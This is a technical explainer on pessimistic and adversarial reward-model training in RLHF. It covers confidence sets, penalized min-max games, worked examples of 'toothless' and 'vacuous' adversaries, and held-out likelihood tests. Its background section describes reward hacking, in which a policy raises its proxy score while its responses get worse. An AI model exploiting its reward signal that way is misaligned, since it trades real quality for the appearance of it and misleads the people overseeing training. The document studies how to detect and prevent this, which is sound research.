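# Detecting a Vacuous or Toothless Adversary in Pessimistic Reward-Model Training

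## Background: training a policy against a pessimistic reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adapts a language model to human judgments. People compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those comparisons by scoring each response, and further training pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses. The reward model is only an estimate from finite data, so a language model trained hard against it can raise its score while its responses get worse, a failure called reward hacking or overoptimization.

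One family of remedies relies on pessimism, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes as lowering rewards where the reward model is uncertain. Some pessimistic methods work on individual responses. They train several reward models and, for instance, give each response the lowest of the scores. Adversarial methods work on the whole policy. They train a single reward model to score the current language model as low as the recorded preferences allow, and train the language model to score well despite this. This adversarial reward model can fail in two opposite ways. It is vacuous if it drifts so far from the preferences that its penalties carry no information about which responses are bad, and toothless if it stays so close to the ordinary reward model that it provides no protection.

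### Preference pairs and the proxy reward

A preference dataset holds N records, each with a prompt x, two responses, and a label for the response that an annotator preferred. The responses usually come from a supervised fine-tuned model, which is a language model trained to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is a policy, which means that it produces each possible response to a prompt with some probability.

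Most work in this area turns the labels into scores through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula of 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every response a to a prompt x has a reward r(x, a), and that the chance of an annotator preferring a to b depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Any candidate reward model therefore assigns a probability to every recorded label, and the preference loss adds up how poorly it predicts them:

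L(r) = − Σ log sigmoid(r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response)).

The sum runs over all N pairs and is measured in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. A pair adds 0.69 nats if the reward model scores both responses equally, 0.13 if the preferred response leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. The reward model with the lowest preference loss is the maximum-likelihood estimate. It is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the unknown true reward behind the annotators' choices.

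The formula uses only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss, so the data can determine rewards only up to a constant per prompt. If two summaries of the same text score 3.2 and 1.2, the difference of 2 predicts how likely annotators are to choose the first, but neither score means anything by itself.

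Where the data are thin, the proxy reward scores some responses too high and others too low, and optimization favors those scored too high. Suppose that a thousand possible responses to a prompt are equally good, and that the proxy reward scores most of them about right, a few too low and a few too high. A policy that maximizes the proxy reward will shift its probability onto the few that score too high, and harder optimization makes this shift more complete. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) explains that the optimized policy also produces outputs unlike those in the training set, so the reward model has to score kinds of responses that were absent from its training data. A good fit to the recorded labels is therefore not enough. The reward model must also be reliable in the regions that optimization reaches, as the statistical survey *Reinforcement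 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

Overoptimization can make a policy much worse. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models to summarize posts and had a larger language model compare the summaries with human ones. The supervised model they started from won 25.6% of these comparisons. After unrestrained optimization on the proxy reward, the policy won only 7.2%. The usual safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's. With this penalty, the policy won 40.2%. A policy optimized on an adversarially trained reward model won 40.8% without a KL penalty. On this task, pessimism prevented the collapse but did only slightly better than the KL penalty. Fresh preference data also help, but when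 Wolf and colleagues collected new comparisons on the latest policy's outputs for four rounds, a small amount of overoptimization remained with every design they tried.

### The constrained game

An adversary cannot simply minimize the policy's expected reward. It could subtract a constant from every response to every prompt, at no cost in preference loss, and push the expectation down without limit. For this reason Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, subtract the expected reward of a fixed reference policy, which in work on language models is usually the supervised fine-tuned model. The difference is the policy's relative value:

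V(π, r) = E[r(x, a) − r(x, b)], with a drawn from the policy π and b from the reference policy.

Any constant per prompt cancels. What remains is the kind of quantity that comparisons can inform.

The second ingredient is a boundary on what the adversary may claim. Zhan and colleagues collect into a confidence set every reward model whose preference loss exceeds the minimum by no more than a chosen slack ζ:

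C(ζ) = {r : L(r) ≤ L(proxy reward) + ζ}.

For example, with 10,000 pairs, a minimum loss of 6,000 nats and a slack of 20, a reward model belongs to the set if its average loss is at most 0.602 nats per pair, compared with 0.600 for the proxy reward. The limit applies to the total loss, so a reward model in the set can predict a few pairs badly if it does well enough on the rest.

The policy and the adversary then play the game

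max over π, min over r in C(ζ), of V(π, r).

The minimizing r is the adversarial reward. The argument for this game is that if the true reward lies in the confidence set, a policy's true relative value is at least its worst-case relative value, so a policy that does well in the worst case also does well under the true reward. The reference policy has relative value zero under every reward model, so if it is among the candidate policies, the best worst-case relative value is at least zero and the learned policy does no worse than the reference.

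This guarantee depends on the true reward being in the set. Zhan and colleagues prove that it is, with high probability, once the slack is large enough, and the required slack grows with the logarithm of the size of the reward-model class. Their theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that some model in the class equals the true reward exactly. For rewards that are linear in d features, the required slack is of the order of d times log N, so the excess allowed per pair shrinks as the dataset grows. The theorem is less helpful for a large neural network, because it leaves a constant of proportionality unspecified and there is no practical way to measure the size of the class precisely enough to calculate a usable slack.

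### The penalized game

The inner minimization is the obstacle in practice. Zhan and colleagues themselves call it computationally hard in general. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2025) and *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) call it intractable for flexible models such as neural networks. With linear rewards, one can approximate the confidence set by an ellipsoid around the proxy reward's parameters and find the ellipsoid's worst point with a formula. With a network, the set is an irregular region in a space of perhaps billions of weights. No formula gives its worst member, and checking whether a given network belongs to it takes a pass over the whole dataset. If a gradient step moves a network outside the set, bringing it back takes a lot of computation, and the search has to start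 over whenever the policy changes.

The common way round this is to drop the boundary and charge the adversary for its preference loss instead:

max over π, min over r, of V(π, r) + β L(r).

A larger penalty weight β keeps the adversary closer to the data. Zhan and colleagues put this version in an appendix as the practical form of their algorithm, without a performance guarantee. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) later focused on a version that adds a KL penalty on the policy, and proved a guarantee for it.

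The penalized form has an implicit confidence set. Suppose that r minimizes the penalized objective for some policy, and that its preference loss is 35 nats above the minimum. Then r is also the worst member of the confidence set with slack 35, because any member with a lower relative value would have a preference loss no higher than r's, and so would have a lower penalized objective. Each β therefore corresponds to some slack, but that slack isn't chosen directly and is known only after the minimization. It depends on the dataset, the reward-model class and the policy, so under a fixed β the effective confidence set can change size as the policy trains. How β translates into a slack, and the slack into a lower score for the policy, has to be measured. Kang and Oh warn that a game loses the statistical guarantee if its penalty is the likelihood gap with no multiplier, which amounts to leaving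 the weight at 1. They replace the likelihood with a penalty on how far the adversary's reward differences move from those of the proxy reward.

Published values of β need care because conventions differ. Liu and colleagues average the preference loss over N pairs, put a weight η on the relative value, and use β for their KL penalty. Dividing their objective by η gives a weight of 1/(ηN) on the summed loss. The factor N is easy to omit. Xu and colleagues define the loss as a sum, but the weight in their theorem equals Liu's 1/η, which fits an average. The appendix of Zhan and colleagues also writes a sum, but its gradient uses one randomly drawn pair without multiplying by N, which in expectation gives the gradient of the average. With 10,000 pairs, the same β weights the loss 10,000 times more heavily if it multiplies the sum instead of the average.

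### One round of training

Training replaces the exact maximum and minimum with gradient steps. Each round of Jia's practical algorithm updates the policy first. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the current adversarial reward scores them, and a gradient step makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The adversary then takes several gradient steps while the policy's weights stay fixed. For each step, the policy and the reference policy both respond to prompts, and the algorithm computes the preference loss on the recorded pairs. The step lowers the rewards of the policy's responses, raises those of the reference policy's responses, and, with weight β, raises the predicted probability of the recorded labels. The next round uses the updated reward.

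The adversary can lower the reward of a policy's response with little or no opposition from the preference term if the response resembles nothing in the dataset. If the response resembles ones that annotators preferred, lowering its reward also makes the recorded labels less probable, so the preference term opposes the change.

Jia, like Kang and Oh, treats the policy as the leader and the adversary as the follower, so training takes several reward steps for each policy step. Xu and colleagues use the opposite order. In their min-max game, they train the reward model to minimize the value that the best policy can achieve against it, then optimize the final policy on the finished reward model. The two orders can give different answers because the min-max value can be larger than the max-min value, though never smaller.

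Liu and colleagues prove that the two orders are equivalent for their objective if the class of reward models is compact and the objective is "convex-like" in the reward. Convex-like means that for any weighted average of two reward models' objective values, some single model in the class gives a value at least as low for every policy. They use the KL penalty in their objective to show that the best policy for the min-max reward also solves the max-min problem. Linear reward models satisfy the convexity condition, but networks of a fixed size may not, because the average of two networks' outputs is generally not the output of a third network of the same size. Xu and colleagues leave out the KL penalty, so Liu's theorem does not cover their game as it stands, and they state a separate bound for the min-max solution.

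All of these results describe exact solutions. A real run alternates noisy gradient steps, which may cycle, settle in a poor local solution, or stop when the compute budget runs out. Xu and colleagues name instability as the main difficulty of adversarial training. A trained network may not be a solution of either game, so one has to check how close it came.

### Coverage

How much the adversary can lower a policy's relative value depends on coverage, meaning how well the preference data determine the reward difference between the policy's responses and the reference policy's. Zhan and colleagues quantify this with a ratio. The numerator is how much a reward model underrates the policy's true relative value, and the denominator is that model's root-mean-square error on the reward differences between paired responses in the data. The coverage coefficient is the largest such ratio over the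 class of reward models, or zero if none is positive. With a coefficient of 3, a reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 can underrate the policy by at most 0.3. With an infinite coefficient, a reward model can be almost perfect on the data and arbitrarily wrong about the policy.

A toy problem from Liu and colleagues shows both cases. It has no prompt and only three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain only comparisons of a with b. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons and a wins 622 of them, the share that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts for a reward difference of 0.5. Let the reference policy always answer b, and let the reward model be a table of three unconstrained numbers, one for each response.

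Response a is well covered by the preference data. To erase its lead over b, the adversary would have to give the two equal rewards, which would raise the summed preference loss by about 30 nats, more than the slack of 20 allows. Response c is uncovered because its reward appears nowhere in the loss. The adversary can therefore lower that reward by 1 or by 100 without raising the loss. Only a bound on the rewards themselves would limit this, and although the theorems assume such a bound, an ordinary reward network lacks one. Against this adversary, the best policy answers a.

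The method can work even if the data cover only one good policy. In the bound that Zhan and colleagues prove, the learned policy's shortfall against a target policy is proportional to the target's coverage coefficient and shrinks like 1/√N. Coverage depends on the reward-model class as well as the data. In a network, similar responses share features, so comparisons of a with b may partly determine the reward of a response c that no annotator saw.

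The drawback of pessimism is that it can steer the policy away from good responses outside the data. If c were the best of the three, with a true reward of 3, the 1,000 comparisons of a with b would be the same. The adversary would therefore lower the reward model's score for c just as far, and the policy would avoid c.

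## What counts as vacuous and what counts as toothless

A trained adversary can be judged against the intended adversary in the constrained game. For a given policy π and slack, the intended adversary is the reward model r in the confidence set that gives π the lowest relative value V(π, r).

Later work uses the same worst case. For example, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies it to rewards that are linear in fixed features. Xu and colleagues describe the aim as a tight lower bound on the policy's true performance. A trained adversary can fail to provide one by giving an estimate that is either far below the true performance or above it.

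A toothless adversary lowers the policy's relative value far less than the confidence set permits. It may fit the preferences very well, but responses that the proxy reward overrates remain attractive. A vacuous adversary imposes penalties that carry no usable information about which responses are bad. Typically it has left the confidence set and gives the policy a very low score only by contradicting comparisons on which annotators largely agreed. An adversary can also be uninformative while staying inside the set, which takes different tests to detect. Neither definition has a sharp threshold, because "far less" and "usable" are matters of degree.

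Papers usually use the terms over-pessimism and too little pessimism, which describe how low the scores are. Over-pessimism covers much milder cases than a vacuous adversary. Xu and colleagues call a method over-pessimistic if it underestimates good policies and so excludes them from training. Their main example is the KL penalty, which applies whether or not the preference data support the policy's move away from the starting model. They consider it too pessimistic about some policies and not pessimistic enough about others. When they added a KL penalty to training on their pessimistic reward, the policy's KL divergence fell from 114 to 11.6 and its win rate against human summaries fell from 40.8% to 36.0%. They attribute the lower win rate to over-pessimism. But the penalized policy still did much better than the supervised model it started from, so the training signal was far from vacuous.

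### Three responses to one prompt

In an invented example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy always answers B. Annotators compared A with B 100 times and preferred A 73 times. They compared C with B only 4 times and preferred C 3 times. The reward model is a table with one freely adjustable score per response. Only differences between scores matter, so B's score can be set to 0.

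Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting proxy score for A is the logarithm of its odds of winning, ln(73/27), or about 0.99. For C it is ln(3/1), or about 1.10. A policy that maximizes the proxy reward therefore always answers C.

That choice rests on little evidence, because C was compared only four times. If C had lost one more comparison, its score would have been 0, and if it had won all four, infinite. One more loss for A would have lowered its score by only 0.05. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) give a more extreme example in *Iterative Data Smoothing*. Their three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. The third response wins its single comparison with probability 0.27. Maximum likelihood then gives it an infinitely higher score than the first, and the policy settles on a response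 whose true reward is 0.

How far the adversary may go depends on the slack. For a single contrast, such as the score of C relative to B, a common choice is 1.92 nats. Twice the excess loss at the true value roughly follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, whose 95% point is 3.84, and the slack is half that. This approximation is crude with only four comparisons. A slack of 1.92 also gives an interval for only one score at a time, and a set meant to contain both scores with 95% confidence would need a slack of about 3.0. The smaller slack is adequate for an illustration.

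The preference loss for A as a function of its score s is

L(s) = 73 ln(1 + e^(−s)) + 27 ln(1 + e^s).

The loss for A has a minimum of 58.33 nats at s = 0.99 and rises by 1.92, to 60.25, at s = 0.57. The loss for C is 3 ln(1 + e^(−s)) + ln(1 + e^s), which has a minimum of 2.25 nats at s = 1.10 and rises by the same amount, to 4.17, at s = −0.96. The lowest credible scores are therefore 0.57 for A and −0.96 for C. A has a slightly lower proxy score than C but a much better worst case, so a pessimistic policy that must pick one response chooses A.

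Any slack between about 0.01 and 11 nats leads to A. At the 99% level, for example, the slack is 3.32 nats and the lowest credible scores are 0.44 and −1.61.

Now suppose that training produces a toothless adversary, one that leaves A at 0.99 and lowers C only from 1.10 to 1.05. C still has the highest score, so the policy still answers C. The adversary has used 0.0009 of the 1.92 nats available and lowered C by about 2% of the amount the confidence set permits.

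Suppose instead that the adversary lowers both A and C by 5, to −4.01 and −3.90, and leaves B at 0. Under this reward model, A beats B with a probability of 2%, although annotators chose A in 73% of the comparisons. The preference loss rises by about 245 nats, of which 236 come from the comparisons of A with B. Scoring all three responses equally would raise it by only 11.5. B now scores highest, so the policy returns to the reference. This adversary is vacuous partly because the penalty is so large and partly because the penalty depends only on whether a response is the reference response. The evidence for A is much stronger than the evidence for C, yet both receive the same penalty, and C still scores higher than A.

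| Reward model | Score of A | Score of C | Excess preference loss (nats) | Best single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.99 | 1.10 | 0 | C |
| Intended adversary for "always A" | 0.57 | 1.10 | 1.92 | C |
| Intended adversary for "always C" | 0.99 | −0.96 | 1.92 | A |
| Toothless adversary | 0.99 | 1.05 | 0.0009 | C |
| Vacuous adversary | −4.01 | −3.90 | 245 | B |

All scores in the table are relative to B.

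An adversary can leave the confidence set without being vacuous. If it lowered C to −1.2 and left A unchanged, the excess loss would be 2.40 nats, somewhat over the limit, but the policy would still choose A for the right reason. This adversary is a little more pessimistic than intended, and a slightly higher confidence level would put it inside the set.

### The worst case belongs to a policy

The table has two intended adversaries because the two lowest scores belong to different reward models. Lowering A's score to 0.57 uses all the allowed excess loss, and so does lowering C's to −0.96. A reward model with both low scores would have an excess loss of 3.84 nats, twice the limit.

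This matters for policies that vary their answers. If a policy answers A and C equally often, the lowest relative value that any single reward model in the set can give it is about 0. Lowering each response separately to its own minimum would give about −0.2. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that an adversary that searches for one bad reward function for the whole policy is less conservative than a penalty on each response according to its own uncertainty. By the standard used here, the response-by-response penalty in the example is over-pessimistic but not vacuous, because it still puts A far above C.

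An intended adversary also offers no general protection against policies other than the one that defines it. The worst case for "always A" leaves C at 1.10. If training stopped there and someone optimized a new policy on the frozen reward, that policy would answer C. This does not make the adversary toothless, because it lowered the relative value of "always A" as far as the set allows. In the max-min game, the adversary responds again as soon as the policy moves to C.

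The min-max game of Xu and colleagues needs a different comparison, because a single reward model must limit every policy at once. With a slack of 1.92 in the example, the best reward model for this game scores A and C equally, at about 0.58. It lowers C's score by only 0.52, while the set permits a drop of about 2.05 against a policy that always answers C. The model is the exact solution of its game, even though it looks weak when judged against that policy. It is also the worst case for one mixture, a policy that answers A about 19 times in 20 and C otherwise. That mixture has a worst-case relative value of 0.58, slightly better than the 0.57 of "always A", because the adversary has to divide its slack between two scores. Anyone testing an adversary's strength therefore has to state which policy they used.

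### A uniform penalty is no penalty

Suppose the adversary subtracts 5 from the scores of A, B and C. The scores become −4.01, −5 and −3.90. The differences between them stay the same, so the preference loss does not change. C still has the highest score, so the policy still chooses it.

The adversary remains equivalent to the proxy reward even if the constant it subtracts differs from prompt to prompt, because the policy has no effect on which prompts it receives. For example, the adversary could subtract 5 from the reward for every answer to one question and 50 for every answer to another. This adversary is completely toothless, but it would look severely pessimistic in a training log that records only the policy's average reward.

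The uniform penalty and the vacuous adversary described earlier look the same in the log, because both give A −4.01 and C −3.90. They differ only in B's score, which is −5 in one case and 0 in the other. A fall in reward can be interpreted only after subtracting the reference policy's reward, computed with the same reward model on the same prompts.

An offset can also hide real pessimism. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) train a policy against the worst of several plausible reward models. They score the policy by its advantage over a reference policy so that constant differences between the models cancel. Suppose we add 5 to every score of the intended adversary for "always C", which gives 5.99 for A, 5 for B and 4.04 for C. For a policy that always answers C, the proxy reward is then the worse of the two models by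 raw score, with 1.10 against 4.04. With raw scores, the adversary would never have any effect. With relative values, the adversary is correctly identified as the worse model, with −0.96 against 1.10.

Zhang and colleagues added reference responses to their objective to keep the method from becoming overly pessimistic. GPT-4 and human raters then compared outputs from versions with and without the references. On a dialogue dataset, the version with references won 36.5% of the comparisons and lost 30.5%. On a summarization dataset, it won 74% and lost 17%. The summarization references were good and the dialogue references were uneven, so the gain probably depends heavily on the quality of the references, and not only on measuring rewards relative to a baseline. Zhang and colleagues prove that the reference term also steers the policy towards the reference responses, which would explain the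 difference.

### Retreat to the reference policy

Because the reference policy's relative value is zero under every reward model, no adversary can lower it. A vacuous adversary makes the relative value negative for every policy that differs noticeably from the reference. The policy then does best by copying the reference, and the value of the game falls to zero. In the example, B has a relative value of 0, higher than A at −4.01 and C at −3.90.

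Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyze the limiting case for reinforcement learning from a fixed log of actions and rewards. An adversarial critic scores the policy relative to the behavior policy that produced the log. A weight β controls how closely the critic has to agree with the logged rewards and transitions, much like the penalty weight on the preference loss. At β = 0 the logged rewards have no effect on the critic, and if the critic is also flexible enough, the game becomes a form of imitation. The critic assigns a low value to any feature that separates the policy's behavior from the logged behavior, and the policy can avoid the low value only by matching the log. In the preference setting, an adversary with a penalty weight near zero would likewise only distinguish the policy's responses from the reference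 policy's.

Cheng and colleagues regard this limit as a useful starting point. They prove that the learned policy is no worse than the behavior policy for every β ≥ 0, provided that the class of critics contains the policy's true value function and the behavior policy is among the candidates. One can therefore start at β = 0 and raise it gradually while checking performance. In one of their control tasks, the learned policy outperformed the behavior policy for β between 0.01 and 10. The result also shows that a guarantee of "no worse than the reference" is weak evidence about the adversary, because a policy that learned nothing from the preferences and reproduced the reference would satisfy it.

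The policy can retreat to the reference even if the adversary works perfectly, because the confidence set may be too large. Fisch and colleagues warn that a set that is too small may contain no good approximation to the true reward, while a set that is too rich forces the policy to be nearly identical to the reference, since for any departure, some reward model in the set will penalize it. They recommend the smallest set that contains a reasonable approximation. In one experiment, a separate reward model chose the preferred response in every pair, and they built such a set from five reward models, each trained on data in which the longer response won a different share of pairs. The set covered uncertainty about one known bias, the effect of length on preference, without including every conceivable reward.

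Their analysis also explains why a larger set pulls the policy back. For a game with a KL penalty, they show that the solution is optimal for some reward model in the set and, among all policies with this property, is the closest to the reference in KL divergence. Enlarging the set adds candidates, so the solution never moves further from the reference. Once the set includes a reward model that gives all responses the same reward, the reference itself becomes a candidate and is therefore the solution. In the example with A, B and C, this reward model enters the set at a slack of about 11.5 nats. Above that slack, no policy has a positive worst-case relative value, even though annotators preferred A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons.

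A retreat to the reference can also be the right outcome. If A had beaten B in only 55 of the 100 comparisons, its proxy score would be 0.20 and its lowest credible score −0.19. With C's worst case at −0.96, the intended adversary would correctly return the policy to B, because the evidence would not establish that either alternative is an improvement. Retreat is a symptom of a vacuous adversary, but diagnosing one also requires checking the preference loss. If the policy has returned to the reference and the adversary's excess loss is 245 nats against a slack of 1.92, the retreat is due to a vacuous adversary. If the excess loss is within a reasonable slack, the data may not support any change.

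The safety of the retreat depends on the reference policy. Liu and colleagues require at minimum that the preference data cover the reference, and in their experiments they use the preferred responses in the dataset. Zhan and colleagues similarly recommend one of the distributions that generated the recorded responses. In the example, if the reference policy always answered C, every response would be measured against one with only four comparisons. The adversary could raise C to 4.10 above B using 1.92 nats, so the worst-case relative value of B would be −4.10, and that of A about −3.1. Pessimism would then keep the policy on C, the least-tested of the three responses, even though the adversary had stayed within the confidence set.

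### Innocent look-alikes

The reward shift is the policy's relative value under the proxy reward minus its relative value under the adversarial reward. The shift that the confidence set permits depends on how much data bear on the policy's responses, so a small shift does not always mean that the adversary is toothless, nor a large one that it is vacuous.

For the policy that always answers A, with 73 wins in 100 comparisons, the intended adversary lowers the relative value from 0.99 to 0.57, a shift of 0.43. With 7,300 wins in 10,000 comparisons, the proxy score would be the same, but the lowest credible score would be about 0.95, and the intended adversary could achieve a shift of only 0.04. That is slightly less than the 0.05 by which the toothless adversary lowered C, but it uses the entire slack of 1.92 nats, and the larger dataset rules out a larger shift. The toothless adversary used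 almost none of its slack and could have lowered C about forty times as far. Where the data are plentiful, a small shift means that the proxy reward was already reliable and the adversary had little to correct.

Large shifts are just as ambiguous. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that pessimistic methods subtract a penalty that grows with uncertainty, so that the policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value might be high. A large penalty on a rare kind of response is part of that design. Zhu and colleagues describe a case where one lucky comparison gives a response an infinite lead. With the well-tested response as the reference and a slack of 1.92 nats, the intended adversary can lower that lead from infinity to −1.76, an infinite correction, and the policy no longer chooses the lucky response.

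Some evidence suggests that penalties of this kind are large where the reward model is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues estimate a response's uncertainty from the features in the reward model's last layer. The estimate is low if the features resemble those of responses in the preference data and high if they differ. To test it, they trained a policy on a 7-billion-parameter proxy reward and used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward, which stands in for human judgment. As training went on and the proxy reward increasingly overrated the policy's responses, the estimated uncertainty generally rose too. A penalty proportional to it would therefore have grown as the proxy reward became unreliable. However, the gold reward only simulates human judgment, and a rising average does not establish that the estimate is highest for the worst responses to each prompt.

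How much a large shift raises the preference loss helps separate the innocent cases from the vacuous ones. The intended adversary lowers C by about 2.05, which raises the loss by 1.92 nats. Lowering A by the same amount, from 0.99 to −1.06, would raise the loss by about 49 nats, because it contradicts 100 comparisons instead of 4.

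## Held-out preference likelihood: does the adversary still explain the data?

The confidence set limits how badly an adversary may predict the recorded preferences, so the natural first check is to measure how well the adversary predicts them. This requires preference pairs that neither the proxy nor the adversary trained on, because a large network can memorize the labels of its training pairs.

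### The paired test

Both reward models score the two responses of each held-out pair. A model's margin on a pair is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the rejected one, and a margin of m costs ln(1 + e^(−m)) nats. For pair i, compute

D_i = adversary's loss on pair i − proxy's loss on pair i.

Suppose the proxy's margin is 1.0 and the adversary's is 0.8. Their losses are 0.313 and 0.371, so D_i is 0.058. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the margins would be −1.0 and −0.8, and D_i would be −0.142, because the adversary favored the rejected response by less. The average of D_i over n pairs is the held-out gap, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the D_i divided by √n. A positive gap means the adversary predicts new labels worse than the proxy does.

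Both models have to score the same pairs, because most of the variation in loss comes from the labels and affects the two models alike. When an annotator picks a response that both models scored low, both losses jump, but the difference between them changes little.

All pairs for one prompt should go on the same side of the split between training and held-out data. Many datasets contain several comparisons per prompt. Ranking four responses, for example, yields six pairs, and a random split could put "A beats B" and "B beats C" in the training data and "A beats C" in the held-out data. A model that memorized the first two labels would get the third right without having learned anything general. Near-duplicate prompts cause the same problem.

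Pairs that share a prompt also carry less information than the same number of unrelated pairs. If 3,000 held-out pairs come from 500 prompts, six per prompt, and the D_i within a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error is 1.9 times as large as the simple formula gives, and the sample is worth about 860 independent pairs. Averaging D_i within each prompt and computing the standard error across the 500 averages corrects for this.

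### Training gap and held-out gap

The confidence set is defined by training loss, so membership doesn't depend on held-out pairs. One pass over the training data gives the adversary's excess loss without sampling error, and the adversary is in the set if that excess is within the slack. The held-out gap is a different quantity, and it can be larger or smaller than the training gap because the proxy has the lowest training loss by construction.

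The training and held-out gaps can have opposite signs, as in a linear reward model with 1,000 features and 50,000 training pairs. In large samples, a maximum-likelihood fit with d free coefficients has a log-likelihood on its training pairs that is on average d/2 nats higher than the true reward's, because it has fitted some of the noise in the labels. On an equal number of fresh pairs, its log-likelihood is on average d/2 nats lower than the true reward's. The true reward would therefore have a training gap of about 500 nats, or 0.010 per pair, and a held-out gap of about −0.010 per pair.

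The true reward's held-out gap is negative on average because no prediction has a lower expected loss than the true probability. If annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time, a model that predicts 73% has an expected loss of 0.583 nats per comparison, and one that predicts 80% has 0.597. The same holds for every fresh pair, so the true reward's expected held-out loss is never higher than the proxy's.

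An overfitted proxy can make a sound adversary look bad on the training data. Suppose the proxy's loss is 0.560 nats per training pair and 0.600 per held-out pair, and the adversary's losses are 0.563 and 0.598. The adversary fits the training labels slightly less well than the proxy but predicts new labels slightly better. An adversary with losses of 0.561 and 0.615 is more worrying, because it fits the memorized labels almost as well as the proxy but distorts the rewards of similar responses. Its training loss might fall within the slack, and only the held-out pairs would show this distortion.

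The intended adversary is the worst member of the set and usually lies on its boundary, so it should predict held-out preferences somewhat worse than the proxy does. A positive held-out gap is therefore not a failure by itself. The gap should be compared with the slack divided by the number of training pairs, adjusted for overfitting, rather than with zero.

### Small gaps and the number of pairs

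A gap of 0.003 nats per pair is 0.5% of a typical loss of 0.600, but it adds up to 150 nats over 50,000 training pairs. An adversary with that training gap would be far outside the confidence set if the slack were 20, but well inside it if the slack were 500. Knowing that two reward models have "about the same loss" is therefore of little use without the losses to three or four decimal places, the number of pairs and the slack.

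Detecting a gap of 0.003 takes only about 2,700 held-out pairs if the proxy's probabilities are roughly right and the adversary changes the margins only slightly. Let δ be the change in margin on a pair and p the probability of the more likely label. The expected extra loss is then about p(1 − p)δ²/2, and the variance of the loss difference is about p(1 − p)δ². The variance is twice the mean, so a gap of 0.003 implies a standard deviation of about √0.006, or 0.077. With 2,700 pairs, the standard error is about 0.0015, half the gap.

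The general rule is n = 8/gap. At this sample size, the measured gap exceeds two standard errors only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detection requires roughly twice as many pairs. If the two models instead scored separate samples, and each model's loss had a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, each sample would need many more pairs, about 222,000.

The same rule limits how small a gap the test can detect. Detecting a gap equal to a slack of ζ nats spread over N training pairs requires about 8N/ζ held-out pairs. With 50,000 training pairs, a slack of 20 nats would require 20,000 held-out pairs. If only 5,000 held-out pairs are available, the smallest detectable gap corresponds to a slack of 80 nats. For tight slacks, the training loss is the only practical check of membership.

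The calculation assumes that the adversary changed many margins a little, but it may have changed a few margins a lot. If the loss is 3 nats higher on one pair in 1,000 and unchanged on the others, the gap is again 0.003, but only about four pairs in a sample of 4,000 produce it. The average and its standard error are then unreliable, and reading the pairs with the largest differences is more informative because it shows which human judgments the adversary contradicts.

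### Theoretical bounds on the slack

All of this presupposes a slack, and the available ways of choosing one disagree by orders of magnitude.

The theoretical slack grows with the logarithm of the size of the reward-model class, which Zhan and colleagues measure by a bracketing number. A bracket is a pair of functions, one above the other and close together, and the bracketing number is the number of brackets needed for every model's predicted preferences to fall inside at least one. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets the slack per pair at (c/N) log(M/δ), where M is a bracketing number, δ is the permitted chance of missing the truth, and c is a constant, so the total slack over N pairs is c log(M/δ).

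For linear rewards, Jia derives a total slack of order d log(Bk/δ), where k is the number of pairs and B bounds the size of the coefficients. If the reward model scores individual tokens, the slack is larger by a factor of at least the response length. In Jia's experiments, the reward model is a linear layer on a frozen LLaMA2-7B network, which supplies d = 4,096 features, and 300 rounds of 32 comparisons yield 9,600 pairs. With B and the unstated constant set to 1 and δ to 0.05, the formula gives a slack of about 50,000 nats. A reward model that scores every response equally has a total loss of only 6,650 nats on those pairs, so it would belong to the set, and pessimism would return the policy to the reference.

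This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns rates of growth. But nobody could run the constrained game with that number, and Jia's experiments instead compare five penalty weights by benchmark accuracy. Xu and colleagues also don't take their experimental penalty weight from their theorem. The theorem's weight depends on the size of the reward-model class, but their experiments use a weight of 10, following a setting from work on direct preference optimization, which trains no separate reward model.

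Some methods use a distance instead of the likelihood to define the set. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from a likelihood-ratio set for linear rewards and enclose the true coefficients in an ellipsoid, which is easy to update as comparisons arrive. Its squared radius contains a factor κ, the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) that the permitted rewards can produce. If reward differences can reach 5, κ is about 150. Because the ellipsoid has to allow for the flattest part of the sigmoid, where large changes in reward hardly affect the predictions, it can be much looser than a set that uses the loss directly.

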